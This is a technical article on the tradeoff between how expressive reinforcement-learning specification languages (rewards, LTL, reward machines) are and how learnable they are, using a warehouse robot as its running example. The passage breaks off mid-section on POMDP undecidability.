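# The tradeoff between how expressive a specification language is and whether agents can learn from it

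## Objectives, environments and guarantees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an unfamiliar environment. A specification defines what counts as acting well. It can take many forms, including a number for every step, a logical formula, a small state machine that keeps score, or a sentence of plain English. Specification languages that can express more generally come with weaker guarantees about the agents that learn from them. Computer scientists have proved theorems about much of this tradeoff, including several central ones in 2021, and a designer can use them to see what they would give up by choosing each language.

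Most practitioners specify tasks with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that moves boxes around a warehouse. Its designer must decide when to reward the robot, how heavily to penalize a collision relative to the reward for a delivery, and how often to give feedback along the way. They argue that this mixes up stating what the robot should accomplish with guiding it while it learns. Logical specifications separate the two, but they have drawbacks.

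### Environments, policies and objectives

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a start state s₀, and a function P that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the example of a robot on a three-by-two grid. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it in place with probability 0.4.

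A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions. Because the environment is random, each policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories.

An objective κ is a function that gives each trajectory w a score κ(w). *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, Yang's 2025 doctoral thesis, requires almost nothing of κ beyond bounded scores, so the definition covers both reward totals and logical formulas. The value of a policy π is its expected score, V(π) = E[κ(w)]. If the objective is a requirement that each trajectory either meets or fails, κ is 1 or 0, and the value is the probability that the agent meets the requirement. The best value, V*, is the highest value that policies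 can attain or come arbitrarily close to. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is at least V* − ε.

The learner knows S, A and s₀ but not P. It has access to a simulator, which Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce to two commands. The command reset() puts the environment back in s₀. The command step(a) takes action a, draws the next state according to P, and returns that state without the probabilities. The simulator may be software or a physical robot. With a physical robot, reset() means that somebody carries it back to where it started. Some theories of reward learning do without resets. Yang keeps them because a general objective scores whole trajectories from the start state, and the learner needs many of these.

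Samples give only estimates of P. Suppose the robot tries "east" 738 times in the same cell. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then puts the observed frequency of success within 0.05 of the true probability, with at least 95% confidence. That is good enough for many purposes, but not all, even when the policy is fixed. For example, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask how to prove that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1. If P is known, one can prove this by assigning each state a nonnegative rank and checking by arithmetic that, outside the target, the rank falls by at least some fixed amount on average at every step. With only a simulator, those averages are estimates, so the check is no longer certain.

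### A warehouse robot with five demands

Suppose a warehouse manager makes five demands of a robot. The first three have standard translations into linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about trajectories. Computer scientists first used LTL to verify systems.

| Demand | In LTL | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dock | F dock | reachability |
| Never enter the wet floor | G ¬wet | safety |
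| Visit both shelves forever | G F shelfA ∧ G F shelfB | recurrence |
| Never use more charge than it has taken on | none | needs an unbounded count |
| Be considerate to the staff | none | no formal definition |

LTL formulas start from propositions such as "dock" or "wet", which are true in some states and false in others. A labelling function supplies this information, so the same formula can serve in many warehouses. Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), there are four temporal operators:

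- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true one step from now.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that.

F shelfA is true at a given step if the robot is at shelf A then or later, and G F shelfA requires this at every step. If the robot made only a thousand visits, F shelfA would be false after the last one, so G F shelfA holds only if the visits never stop. With the operators reversed, F G shelfA is true if the robot eventually arrives at shelf A and stays there for good. The "until" formula ¬wet U dock keeps the robot off the wet floor until it reaches the dock but lets it cross the wet floor afterwards, whereas F dock ∧ G ¬wet requires it to reach the dock and stay off the wet floor permanently.

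These formulas differ in when a trajectory settles them. A robot satisfies F dock as soon as it reaches the dock, but no finite number of steps can prove that it never will. It violates G ¬wet the first time wet is true, and until then the formula remains unsettled. No finite number of steps can settle G F shelfA either way. By contrast, the first 15 steps always settle "reach the dock within 15 steps". An objective is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps always settle it.

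To check the battery demand, one keeps a running count of units charged minus units used and reports a violation if the count would drop below zero. Because the battery has unbounded size, the count can grow without limit, so no device with a fixed number of internal states can hold it. A stack can hold it by adding a token for each unit charged and removing one for each unit used, with a violation reported when there is no token left to remove. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds such a stack to a scoring machine that otherwise has finite memory. The manager can recognize when the staff are being treated considerately, but he has no formula for it.

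### Automata, reward machines and the product

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, an alphabet of input letters, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and letter, and a set of accepting states. In *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026), each letter is the set of propositions true at one step, and the automaton for a temporal formula about finite runs ends in an accepting state exactly when the run satisfies the formula. An infinite trajectory has no last state, so its automaton uses another test, such as whether it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Objectives that a finite automaton can check on infinite trajectories are called omega-regular, and they include everything that LTL can express.

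*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same device to give rewards. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a start state. It moves between states according to which propositions are currently true, and gives rewards that depend on its state. In one example, a robot fetches coffee in an office. The machine stays in its start state until the robot picks up the coffee, then moves to a second state, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot goes on to reach the office. If the robot breaks a decoration on the way, the machine stops and gives no reward. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state. It has no memory, so it cannot capture even a round trip along a corridor, where, as Jothimurugan and colleagues point out, the right reward depends on whether the robot is on its way out or back.

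The policy needs access to the machine's memory, and the product MDP is the standard way to provide it. For example, the errand "shelf A, then the dock" is written in LTL as F (shelfA ∧ F dock). The environment has three states: a hall, where the robot starts, shelf A and the dock. The robot has two actions, left and right. In the hall, left takes it to the shelf and right takes it to the dock, each with probability 0.8. Otherwise the wheels slip and it stays in the hall. From the shelf or the dock, either action leads back to the hall.

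The reward machine for the errand also has three states: 0 (shelf still to visit), 1 (shelf visited, dock still to come) and 2 (done). It moves from 0 to 1 when the robot enters shelf A, and from 1 to 2 when the robot enters the dock. It gives a reward of 1 on the move into state 2 and no reward otherwise.

A robot that decides by location alone is in trouble in the hall. Always going left, it never sees the dock; always going right, it never sees the shelf. (It could toss a coin each time and would finish eventually, after some wasted trips.) The product MDP solves this by pairing each place with each state of the machine:

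| Product state | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, 0) | (shelf A, 1) with 0.8; stays with 0.2 | (dock, 0) with 0.8; stays with 0.2 |
| (dock, 0) | (hall, 0) | (hall, 0) |
| (shelf A, 1) | (hall, 1) | (hall, 1) |
| (hall, 1) | (shelf A, 1) with 0.8; stays with 0.2 | (dock, 2), reward 1, with 0.8; stays with 0.2 |
| (any place, 2) | machine stays in 2, no reward | machine stays in 2, no reward |

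The robot can reach seven of the nine pairs. For instance, it is never at shelf A with the machine in state 0, because entering the shelf moves the machine to state 1. The best policy goes left in (hall, 0) and right in (hall, 1). This policy is memoryless on the product and has a small finite memory in the original environment. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) gives this correspondence in general for reward machines with discounted rewards.

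The learner can build the product without knowing P. It calls step(a) in the real environment, sees where the robot lands and updates the machine accordingly, so Alur and colleagues count the product as a conversion that a learner can perform with only a simulator.

A reward machine produces an infinite stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, which must be combined into one score. The discounted sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the quickest possible run of the errand takes three steps and scores 0.9² = 0.81, while the best policy averages about 0.77 because of the slipping. Late rewards add little to the score. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, those from step t onwards add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and t = 50, this is about 0.05 out of a possible total of 10.

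The limit average, by contrast, is the average of the first t rewards as t grows without bound, so the rewards in the first million steps don't affect it. A machine that gives a reward of 1 only once, like the one above, has a limit average of zero whatever the robot does. If the machine instead gives a reward of 1 at every step after the errand is done, the value of a policy is exactly its probability of completing the errand.

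### What "can the agent learn it?" might mean

People who ask whether an agent can learn a task may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same objective.

One question is whether a designer who knows P has an algorithm that always halts with the best policy, or at least the best value. If such an algorithm exists, the problem is decidable. This involves computation but no learning. The problem is decidable for omega-regular objectives, and Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) recall the method in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. The algorithm first finds the set X of states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1, then finds the policy with the highest probability of reaching X. Finding X requires knowing which moves are possible, but not their probabilities. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes this reduction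 of all omega-regular objectives to reachability as standard. For the two-shelf demand, X contains the states from which the robot can shuttle between the shelves forever without fail.

When the learner does not know the transition probabilities P and has only the simulator, its sample complexity is the number of steps it must take before its policy is close to optimal. This number cannot be inferred from decidability, because a method that is exact when given exact probabilities may go badly wrong when given estimates.

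Most learning algorithms maximise rewards, so a designer who starts from a formula usually converts it into rewards. Alur and colleagues call a conversion optimality-preserving if the best policies for the rewards are also best for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. Yang shows how an ad hoc conversion can fail, using a grid on which a robot should reach a flag without stepping in water and each attempted move has a 0.1 chance of slipping. The designer rewards the flag and penalises the water. The robot wades through the water to save time if the penalty is too mild, and never leaves its starting tile if it is too harsh. The probability of doing the intended task is close to zero at both extremes and peaks for penalties between roughly 0.5 and 4. This workable range shifts when the discount factor γ goes from 0.8 to 0.9. Even a fast and accurate learning algorithm could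 produce a robot that never moves, because the right penalty depends on probabilities that the designer does not know.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The stronger of the two usual guarantees is PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". An objective is PAC-learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function C such that, for every ε > 0, every δ between 0 and 1, and every MDP with |S| states and |A| actions, the algorithm takes at most C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|) samples and returns a policy π with

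Pr[ V(π) ≥ V* − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the tolerated shortfall (the "approximately") and δ is the tolerated risk of an unlucky training run (the "probably"). Suppose the best policy reaches the dock with probability 0.9, and the manager sets ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Training must then have at least a 99% chance of producing a policy that reaches the dock with probability 0.85 or more.

The most important part of the definition is that C may not depend on P, so the same number of samples must be enough for every environment of the given size, including ones with very unlikely transitions. This lets the learner calculate in advance when to stop. Definitions vary in the details. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) also requires the number of samples to grow no faster than a polynomial, a condition that Yang's thesis later drops.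 Alur and colleagues let the learner output a new policy after every step and limit how many of these policies are not ε-optimal.

Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee. It requires that V(πₙ) approach V* with probability 1 as n goes to infinity, where πₙ is the learner's policy after n steps. It sets no bound on how long this takes, and it may take far longer in one environment than in another of the same size. A manager who stops training after a million steps therefore has no guarantee of how well the robot will perform.

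For discounted rewards, PAC algorithms exist and Q-learning converges in the limit. Logical objectives mostly have only the weaker guarantee, convergence in the limit. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable only if it is finitary. This rules out even F dock, but Palasamudram and colleagues have an algorithm for such reachability objectives whose policies converge in the limit.

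## Place the objective in the order of expressiveness

To choose a language, a designer has to know how expressive it must be to state the objective. One measure is how much of the future the objective depends on, and another is how much memory a machine needs to check it. An objective can rank low on one and very high on the other.

### How much of the future matters

Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, classified pass-or-fail objectives by how the finite beginnings of a trajectory determine the verdict. Imagine a lamp on the robot. At every step, a fixed rule looks at everything that has happened so far and switches the lamp on or off. The class of an objective depends on what the lamp must do for the trajectory to pass. With the variant that Yang and colleagues use, there are seven classes:

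| Class | The trajectory passes exactly when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | the lamp is on at step H, for a fixed H | dock ∨ X dock |
| Guarantee | the lamp is on at least once | F dock |
| Safety | the lamp is on at every step | G ¬wet |
| Obligation | an and/or combination of guarantee and safety demands holds | F dock ∧ G ¬wet |
| Recurrence | the lamp is on infinitely often | G F shelfA |
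| Persistence | the lamp is off only finitely often | F G shelfA |
| Reactivity | an and/or combination of recurrence and persistence demands holds | G F shelfA ∧ F G ¬wet |

Applying the test means finding a rule that works. For example, the formula G (order → F delivery) requires that a delivery eventually follow every order. A suitable rule turns the lamp on whenever no order is waiting. Under this formula, one delivery clears all the waiting orders. The trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when the lamp comes on infinitely often, so this is a recurrence objective.

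The classes are nested. Finitary objectives are those that are both guarantee and safety. Obligation contains guarantee and safety, recurrence and persistence each contain obligation, and reactivity contains them all. For instance, F dock is also a recurrence objective, because a rule can leave the lamp on for good once the robot has reached the dock. The lowest class that fits an objective is therefore the most informative. Negating an objective swaps guarantee with safety and recurrence with persistence, which helps when failure is easier to describe than success.

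*Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) gives a shortcut for classifying LTL formulas by how their operators nest. The first step is to push every "not" inwards until it is directly in front of a proposition. The class then depends on which temporal operators remain and how they nest. F and U require something to happen eventually. G does not, and neither does "weak until" (W), which is like U except that the awaited event may never come if the first condition holds forever. A formula with only X is finitary. With only X, F and U it is a guarantee formula, and with only X, G and W it is a safety formula. G or W around F or U, as in G F, gives recurrence, and the reverse nesting, as in F G, gives persistence.

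The shortcut can place a formula too high in the order. For example, G F G shelfA has three layers but means the same as F G shelfA. Every LTL formula has an equivalent within reactivity, and Esparza and colleagues give a procedure that finds one at most exponentially longer than the original. The mp_class function in Spot, a free software library, finds a formula's class automatically.

Manna and Pnueli also recommended using the classes as a checklist to avoid leaving out requirements. Their example is an algorithm for sharing a resource between processes. If its designer requires only that no two processes hold the resource at once, an algorithm that never gives it to any process satisfies the specification. Similarly, a parked robot satisfies G ¬wet. Anyone who writes a specification made up entirely of safety requirements should ask what the robot is supposed to get done.

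### How much memory a check needs

Manna and Pnueli put no limit on the rule that switches the lamp, so it could be trivial or one that no computer can carry out. The second measure of expressiveness is the kind of machine that can carry out the rule.

LTL cannot express everything that a finite automaton can check. The standard counterexample, which Pierre Wolper pointed out in 1983, is "p is true at every even step". An automaton only needs to remember whether the current step is even or odd and whether p has been false at any even step. The LTL formula p ∧ G (p → X X p) is too strict, because if p is true at step 1, it must also be true at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

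*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) explains why no other formula works either. A formula whose operators nest n deep cannot distinguish two trajectories that differ only in how many times they repeat some block, provided that both repeat it more than n times. Consider a trajectory on which p is true for i steps, false for one step and true ever after. Counting from step 0, it meets the demand if i is odd and violates it if i is even. The formula has the same truth value for i = n + 1 and i = n + 2, so it is wrong about one of them.

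LTL cannot count repetitions in twos, threes or any longer cycle. This is the only difference in expressiveness between LTL and the omega-regular objectives, and it may not matter much in practice. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that LTL can express every omega-regular objective that is positional. Roughly, an objective is positional if a player pursuing it in a game never needs memory to win.

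A finite automaton can't check the battery demand, but a single counter can, because the stack would hold only one kind of token. A single stack is not enough if we instead demand that the robot visit the dock at perfectly regular intervals of its own choosing. *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages* (2016) proves that no finite automaton can check whether p holds periodically for some unspecified period. If the robot makes no other visits, the machine has to store the length of the first interval and compare every later one with it. A single stack loses the stored length during the first comparison, but two counters can preserve it, because one counts up while the other counts down.

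Counters have a weakness of their own if the machine may update them only once per step. Suppose the robot takes a list of n orders, each for shelf A or shelf B, and must then serve them in the order in which they came. There are 2ⁿ possible lists. After n steps, a machine with k counters can be in only about nᵏ different conditions, so for long lists it must confuse some of them. A stack fails too, as it returns the list backwards. An ordinary computer program has no trouble. (If the machine may make as many updates as it likes between steps, the distinction disappears: two counters can then imitate any program.)

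Some objectives are impossible for any program to check reliably. Suppose the robot writes software for customers and must never hand over a program that would run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop, so no algorithm can always tell whether the robot has violated this objective. It is still a safety objective, because a single bad handover violates it.

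Yang calls an objective computable only if an algorithm can calculate its score to any desired accuracy from a finite part of the trajectory. G F shelfA is not computable in this sense, even though a two-state automaton can check it, because no finite part of the trajectory determines whether it holds. Yang represents non-computable objectives as limits of computable ones. F dock needs one limit, of "dock within n steps" as n grows. G F shelfA needs two nested limits of "at least m visits within n steps", taken first as n grows and then as m grows.

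### The robot's five demands

| Demand | Future | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dock | guarantee | finite automaton |
| Never enter the wet floor | safety | finite automaton |
| Visit both shelves forever | recurrence | finite automaton |
| Never use more charge than it has taken on | safety | one counter |
| Be considerate to the staff | cannot be placed | cannot be placed |

For the two shelves, the lamp comes on each time the robot completes a round of both. The two measures differ most clearly on the battery demand, which needs more memory than anything in LTL but requires looking no further ahead than G ¬wet does, because the moment of failure is always visible.

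Manna and Pnueli showed that joining recurrence objectives with "and" produces another recurrence objective. The first four demands together are therefore a recurrence objective that needs a finite automaton with one counter.

The manager has no formula for the last demand, consideration, so he can only place substitutes for it in the order. "Never pass within a metre of a person" is a safety property, and "whenever someone asks, eventually clear the aisle" is a recurrence property. The classification does not show whether either one captures consideration.

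### Which policies come out ahead

So far, objectives have judged trajectories one at a time. One can also compare specification languages by the rankings of policies they can produce. These rankings matter because learning seldom finds the best policy, so a reward function must also rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that the problem would be trivial if a task were just one desired policy, because every deterministic memoryless policy is optimal under some reward function.

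*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov rewards, the ordinary reward functions that depend only on the latest step. It defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of fixed-length trajectories. It proves that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples is "always move in the same direction". In the warehouse, suppose the manager wants the robot to go the same way at two junctions but does not care whether that is left or right. If "left at both" and "right at both" are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal at each junction, so going left at one and right at the other is also optimal, which the manager did not want. LTL handles this task easily with G left ∨ G right, because its automaton records which side the robot chose first.

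Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting no reward function could express some of the sets. The share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but the environment must be known. They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them.

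Skalse and Abate looked at three types of task that people plainly do want:

- **Several objectives at once.** A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a fixed weighted sum of them. That excludes "safety first, then deliveries", "maximise whichever customer is worst off", and "maximise deliveries subject to a minimum level of safety", apart from degenerate cases.
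- **Caution about risk.** A person may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. One might hope to build this in by replacing the reward function with another whose total is a concave function of the original total. For discount factors of at least 0.5, this is impossible. Two reward functions that rank all trajectories alike can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant.
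- **Keeping options open.** "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what the robot could do, whether or not it does it. For any one known environment a reward function can express this, essentially by listing the states from which return is possible. No single reward function does so in all environments, unless the dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. LTL cannot express it either, since its formulas concern only what happens.

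Agents can still learn many of these tasks, but not with a standard reward maximiser. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for lexicographic priorities, constraints, risk and some tasks of the last type.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) makes the widest comparison, covering 17 ways of specifying objectives. For every ordered pair, it determines whether the first can, in every environment, produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the second can. LTL, reward machines with discounting, and limit-average rewards are mutually incomparable, since each can produce a ranking that neither of the others can.

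The warehouse example shows why. A policy that strays onto the wet floor with probability q at every step satisfies G ¬wet with probability 1 if q = 0 and with probability 0 for any q > 0. With a penalty of 1 per lapse and γ = 0.9, its expected discounted penalty is 10q, which changes continuously with q. Discounting can also rank three policies that always reach the dock in exactly 3, 5 and 8 steps in that order, but an LTL formula gives each of them 1 or 0, so at least two must tie. The limit average ignores any finite number of initial steps, so it gives all three the same value if they behave identically after reaching the dock.

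Comparing languages by memory and comparing them by how they rank policies can give different results. Reward machines can't express every LTL objective, even though they are finite automata and finite automata can check everything in LTL and more. The difference is in how the automaton's moves become a score: reward machines discount rewards, while LTL judges the whole infinite run. Other objectives appear in only one of the comparisons. "Succeed with probability at least 0.5, with no credit for more" ranks policies, but Subramani and colleagues prove that no way of scoring individual trajectories can reproduce that ranking, so the objective falls outside the Manna-Pnueli classes. The classes are the better guide for pass-or-fail demands, partly because Yang and colleagues state their learnability theorem in terms of them, while the rankings matter more for trade-offs.

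Subramani and colleagues also argue that none of the 17 formalisms is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. They proved the claims about expressiveness, but the claim about optimisation is a judgement, and they say they did not assess tractability. Their comparison leaves out policies with memory, though many but not all of the results carry over to them.

### The reward hypothesis

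Many researchers doubt that these counterexamples count against reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for this to be true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over finite histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

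- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

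Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that the utility u of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

and the better prospect is always the one with the higher expected utility. The discount may vary from step to step, which gives the designer more freedom than Abel and colleagues or Skalse and Abate allow.

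The first four axioms are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They already guarantee a kind of reward, the change in utility at each step, but this reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence, so dropping it requires only more memory. In the keep-to-one-side task, for example, the manager prefers left after a left turn and right after a right turn, so no nonnegative γ(t) can fit both preferences. Adding the first turn to the state, much as a product MDP does, solves the problem. A similar addition handles some kinds of risk aversion.

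Bowling and colleagues also have a good answer to another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one just in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so it is hard to see what goal could favour one over the other.

Constraints are more troublesome because they can violate independence. Suppose the manager wants as many deliveries as possible with at most one expected collision per shift. Plan A makes 50 deliveries with 1 expected collision, and plan B makes 80 with 2, so he chooses A. Now let a coin toss decide whether the robot works at all that day. Plan A now averages 25 deliveries and 0.5 collisions, and plan B averages 40 deliveries and 1 collision, so he switches to B. No fixed penalty per collision can reproduce this switch, because a penalty above 30 deliveries favours A both times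 and a penalty below 30 favours B both times.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the manager's limit is a crude stand-in for a tradeoff he hasn't worked out. When that is true, as it often is, he should work it out. But if a regulator or an insurer sets the limit, he isn't free to trade it away, and an algorithm for constrained problems suits him better than a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a related objection to completeness, arguing that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable values. Consideration for the staff may well involve such values, for example when sparing one worker's back means interrupting another's break.

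## Check whether the task could be solved if the environment were known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities P can simulate the environment and run any learning algorithm on the simulation. So if a task cannot be solved even with full knowledge of P, no learner will solve it either. This may be because even the best policy succeeds too rarely to be useful, or because no algorithm can compute the highest achievable probability of success. The second problem never arises for an omega-regular objective in a finite MDP whose state the agent can see, because a standard method always computes that probability.

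### From a formula to a set of target states

The method first turns the formula into an automaton, usually a deterministic one with a parity condition. Each state has a number, called its priority, and a trajectory passes if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Every omega-regular objective has such an automaton, but for an LTL formula of length n, the number of states can grow as fast as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

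To see why, suppose that parcels carry codes of k bits. The robot scans some parcels, then a customer asks for one code, and the formula requires that the robot has already scanned it. This formula can be written in LTL by comparing the codes bit by bit, and its length grows with k². But because the customer may ask for any code, a deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each set of codes the robot could have scanned. With k = 5 there are 32 codes and 2³² sets of codes, so the automaton needs more than 4 billion states.

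A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trajectory if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. It could guess which parcel the customer will want and remember only that code, so exponentially many states are enough. But in a product MDP, the policy has to make the guesses without knowing the future. If an automaton has to guess a coin toss one step ahead, every trajectory has a correct guess, so the automaton accepts them all, but no policy guesses right more than half the time. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the nondeterministic automata that are safe to use, which are those whose product has the correct value for every finite MDP. These automata don't remove the worst case, because Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1995 that finding the best probability of satisfying an LTL formula in a known MDP can take doubly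 exponential time in the formula's length. Short formulas usually don't cause this problem, and the two-shelf demand needs only a few automaton states.

The next step is to form the product MDP, in which each state takes the priority of its automaton state, and find its end components. An end component is a set of states, with some allowed actions for each, such that the allowed actions never lead out of the set and make every state in it reachable from every other. With probability 1, the states and actions that a trajectory repeats forever form an end component. The trajectory therefore passes if the lowest priority in that component is even, and such a component is called accepting.

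Once inside an accepting end component, the robot should keep choosing at random among all the allowed actions, which takes it to every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1. Just staying inside is not enough because, as *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) points out, an accepting component may contain smaller ones that are not accepting. For example, a robot that has to keep visiting both shelves forever could settle at shelf A without leaving the larger component. The last step is to maximise the probability of reaching an accepting end component.

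### A four-state example

Suppose the robot should work at shelf A infinitely often and step onto the wet floor only finitely often. In LTL this is G F shelfA ∧ F G ¬wet. The priority can depend on the robot's current location alone, so the automaton needs no memory and the product has the same four states as the warehouse.

| State | Priority | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall (start) | 3 | wait | stays in the hall |
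| | | short cut | shelf with 0.7; pit with 0.3 |
| | | long way | wet floor with 0.9; pit with 0.1 |
| Wet floor | 1 | go on | shelf with 0.8; stays with 0.2 |
| Shelf A | 2 | work | stays at the shelf |
| | | patrol | wet floor |
| Pit | 3 | wait | stays in the pit |

There are five end components. Waiting in the hall and waiting in the pit are two of them, each with lowest priority 3. The shelf and the wet floor together form two more, one with "patrol" and "go on" and one that also allows "work", and both have lowest priority 1. The only accepting one is the shelf with "work", whose lowest priority is 2. It lies inside a larger component that is not accepting, so an algorithm that checked only the largest components would miss it. To find it, the algorithm must delete the states that give the larger component its odd lowest priority, here the wet floor, and search what is left.

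The task is now to reach the shelf. From the wet floor the robot can repeat "go on" until it succeeds, so its probability there is 1, and in the pit it is 0. In general the best values satisfy

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the hall this gives V(hall) = max{V(hall), 0.7, 0.9}. The true answer is 0.9, by the long way, but 0.95 and 1 also solve the equation, because a robot that waits keeps whatever value one assumes for the hall. An algorithm that starts from an upper estimate of 1 would never bring it down. Palasamudram and colleagues deal with this by collapsing such an end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that lead out of it.

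If the manager requires a success rate of 0.95, he now knows before training anything that he must either put a rail around the pit or require a lower one.

### Why only the possible moves matter for certainty

In the example, the almost-sure winning set (the states from which some policy succeeds with probability 1) contains the shelf and the wet floor, whatever the probabilities of the possible moves. With a success rate of 0.8, the chance that the robot is still on the wet floor after ten attempts is about one in ten million. With a rate of 0.01, it would need far more attempts on average, but it would still reach the shelf with probability 1.

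The same argument works in any finite MDP. If a memoryless policy can reach the target from every state it might visit, then there are a number of steps n and a probability q > 0 such that, from any of those states, the robot reaches the target within n steps with probability at least q. The chance that it misses the target in k consecutive runs of n steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows, however small q is. The winning set therefore changes only if the set of possible moves changes. For example, a rail that prevented every fall into the pit would add the hall to the winning set.

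The value of the hall does depend on the probabilities. If the long way succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the short cut would be better. So the probabilities matter only for reaching the almost-sure winning set, not for finding it, which makes reachability the core problem for every omega-regular objective. Palasamudram and colleagues note that finding the set takes less than quadratic time, and that an algorithm that learns reachability objectives in the limit can therefore be used to learn all omega-regular objectives in the limit.

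All this relies on there being finitely many states. Suppose an unbounded counter starts at 1 and goes up with probability p and down otherwise. It hits zero with probability 1 if p is at most one half, but not if p is larger, although the possible moves are the same. (For recursive MDPs, whose stack can grow without limit, the general problem is undecidable.)

### When the agent cannot see the state

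A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with a finite set of observations and a function that assigns one observation to each state. The policy may use only the observations and actions so far. If two aisles look the same to the robot's camera, they have the same observation, and the robot can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there. If all states have the same observation, the robot is blind, and its policy is a list of actions, possibly with some random choices.

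No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold, even if the agent receives no observations. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon published a detailed proof in 2003, based on one that Condon and Richard Lipton had sketched in 1989. Rote gives a self-contained version in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (2024).

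The proof starts from machines with two counters. These are powerful enough for Turing's result to apply, so no algorithm can always tell whether one will halt. The proof turns such a machine into an environment where the blind robot's actions spell out a record of the machine's computation, including the state and both counters at every step. The robot is supposed to reach the goal only if the record is genuine and ends with the machine halting. The environment's finite memory is enough to check the format and the changes of state, but the counters may grow without limit, so the environment can't check directly that each counter value follows from the one before.

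The environment checks them with coins instead. To compare two blocks of lengths i and j, it uses two players. D (for "different") tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in the first block and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second. S (for "same") tosses a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in the two blocks. A player scores if one of their coins comes up heads every time and neither of the opponent's does. If i = j, each coin gets 2i tosses and the players have equal chances. If i = 10 and j = 22, the red coin gets only 20 tosses while the blue and green coins get 32 each, so D is at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely to score as S. The environment also tracks i − j modulo 12, which reveals any difference that is not a multiple of 12.

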